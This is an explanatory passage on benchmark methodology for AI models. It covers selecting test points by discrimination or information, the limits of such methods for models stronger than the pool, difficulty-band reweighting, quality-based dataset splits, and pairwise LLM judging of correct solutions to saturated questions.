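Zhou and colleagues tested this by choosing 1,000 of their 41,871 points in several ways and comparing the resulting rankings with the ranking from the arenas, where people vote on answers. The table shows Kendall's τ between the two rankings and the standard deviation of the scores, which follows from the published variances:

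| Points used | τ, all models | τ, strong models only | Spread, all models | Spread, strong models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 20.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 | 20.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 with highest discrimination | 0.60 | 0.38 | 42.5 points | 0.0 points |
| 1,000 with highest information | 0.69 | 0.90 | 6.2 points | 5.5 points |

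Selecting test points by discrimination alone gave the strong models practically identical scores. The most discriminating points are apparently so easy for these models that they only separate strong models from weak ones, which is a good reason to consider difficulty too.

Selecting test points by information raised agreement with the arena votes from 13 to 20 of the 21 pairs of strong models, assuming as before that there are seven such models. The votes played no part in the selection, so this is good evidence that the chosen points measure something people notice, although it comes from only seven models.

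Among all ten models, however, agreement rose by only one pair, from 37 of 45 to 38. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 points, six of the seven remaining disagreements involve a weak model, and the full benchmark ranked all those pairs correctly. The weak models probably guess on most of these points, so their order is partly luck.

### Models stronger than the pool

Every method here relies on what earlier models could do. Suppose every model in the pool fails the same 20% of a benchmark's points. These points all have the same column of zeros in the response matrix, so clustering by answers puts them in one group with one representative. A new model that solves half of these points and everything else scores 90% on the full benchmark, but the short test will give it 80% or 100%, depending on whether it solves the representative.

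Adaptive tests have a similar problem. Hofmann and colleagues explain that their fit effectively gives all the unsolved points the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these points, and the test can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new models, which requires running those models on far more points than the short test contains.

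RepCore might work better, since hidden states can differ between two points that every source model fails. But Zhang and colleagues randomly split one pool of models into source and target models, so they didn't test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also split at random, and they warn that their chosen points may not stay informative for future models.

### Reweighting and difficulty bands

An evaluator who has already run the whole benchmark can change the weights instead. The simplest way is to sort the points into bands of difficulty and report accuracy in each. Here two invented models answer the same 1,000 points:

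| Band | Points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 150 | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| Hard | 50 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Average, original mix | 1,000 | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Average, equal weight per band | 1,000 | 72.5% | 76.0% |

A leads on the original mix and B leads when the bands count equally, and both averages are valid. A user whose inputs are mostly easy should prefer A, and one who handles the easy cases another way should prefer B. Publishing the bands lets readers apply their own weights. Sun and colleagues' uniform target, which also spreads weight evenly over difficulty, is one default for readers with no particular use in mind.

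Reweighting adds noise, though. When the bands are weighted equally, each hard point counts 16 times as much as an easy one. By the unpaired calculation, the standard error of the gap grows from 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points, so B's lead of 3.5 percentage points is less than one standard error. The hard band has only 50 test points, on which the two models differ by five correct answers, and no weighting can make up for such a small sample.

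The difficulty bands should also be set using models outside the comparison. If A's own mistakes decide which points count as hard, A will score badly on the hard band for the same reason that a model scores badly on points collected to fool it.

### Partitioning a dataset by estimated quality

Researchers can also use the same estimates to choose which points go into the test set. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025) used 100 models from ten families to estimate the difficulty, discrimination and guessing of every point in four medical datasets. They then split each dataset 70/30 into training and test sets. Some splits were balanced, with low, medium and high values in both sets. Others were extreme, such as training on the points with the highest guessing values and testing on those with the lowest.

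On the liver dataset ilpd, average accuracy was about 71% for the splits balanced by difficulty and guessing, comparable to random splits, and about 50% for the extreme splits by guessing. But 71% of the patients in ilpd belong to one class, so a classifier that always picks that class would match the accuracy of the best splits. The experiment shows that an unlucky split can give badly misleading results, but it is weaker evidence that balanced splits are better than random ones. The effect of the test points alone is hard to judge, because each split also changed the training data.

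### Judging solutions to questions that models get right

When several models solve the same question, the response matrix records a 1 for each of them, but their written solutions may differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these solutions reveal which model is stronger. The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They called a point saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group (the reference models) all got it right. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to saturated points, and the researchers measured each new model's true ability on the remaining, harder points.

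They compared five methods:

- The baseline gives every new model the average ability of the reference models.
- Text features, such as length and the rate of hedging words, feed a regression.
- Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, feed a similar regression.
- In absolute scoring, a language model rates each solution from 1 to 10.
- In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same question and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders.

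To turn pairwise verdicts into an ability estimate, the researchers first measure how strongly the judge's preferences track known differences in ability between reference models. Suppose a new model wins 30 of 40 comparisons against a reference model of ability 0.5. Adding one to both the wins and the losses, to avoid extreme values, gives log-odds of ln(31/11) ≈ 1.04. If the log-odds rise by 0.8 for each unit of ability, the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.04/0.8 = 1.8. The researchers then average over many reference models and benchmarks, and pull the result towards the reference average.

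The table shows the mean squared error in ability for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
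| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of about five and was the only method that beat the baseline significantly overall. One physics question from GPQA Diamond shows why comparing can work better than rating. Two models chose the same correct option, but the stronger model also proved its answer. The judge preferred the solution with the proof regardless of the order in which it saw the two, but gave each a 6 when it rated them separately.

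But the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In coding, the average ability of the models rose from about 0.3 in late 2025 to 1.3 in early 2026, which alone gives the baseline a squared error of about 1. A baseline that assumed the usual rate of progress would have been harder to beat.

The method can also fail badly. Judges from late 2024 gave estimates 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The method costs $55–105 for each half-year's models, compared with $2–7 for absolute scoring.

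The definition of "saturated" turns out to matter a great deal. Three strong models may solve a question that weaker ones miss, so the researchers repeated the analysis with stricter definitions. The table gives the error of pairwise judging as a fraction of the baseline's:

| Domain | Three strongest reference models solve the point | Six strongest solve it | Every reference and new model solves it |
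|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| All domains | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

On the points in the last column, which are the closest to trivial, the advantage shrinks to a factor of two overall and disappears in science, the domain that includes the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond and ARC. Part of the change occurs because points that leave the saturated set join the harder set that defines true ability. The researchers also suggest that science questions often produce short solutions, which leave a judge little to compare. Coding and cybersecurity tasks produce long records of actions that can differ a lot even when every model succeeds.

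A classifier that outputs only a label is the extreme case. If two image classifiers both answer "lynx", a judge has nothing to compare. If they also report probabilities, log loss can distinguish them, as it does in TabArena. But log loss depends on how well-judged their confidence is as well as on whether their answers are correct, so it can rank two classifiers differently than accuracy on harder points would.
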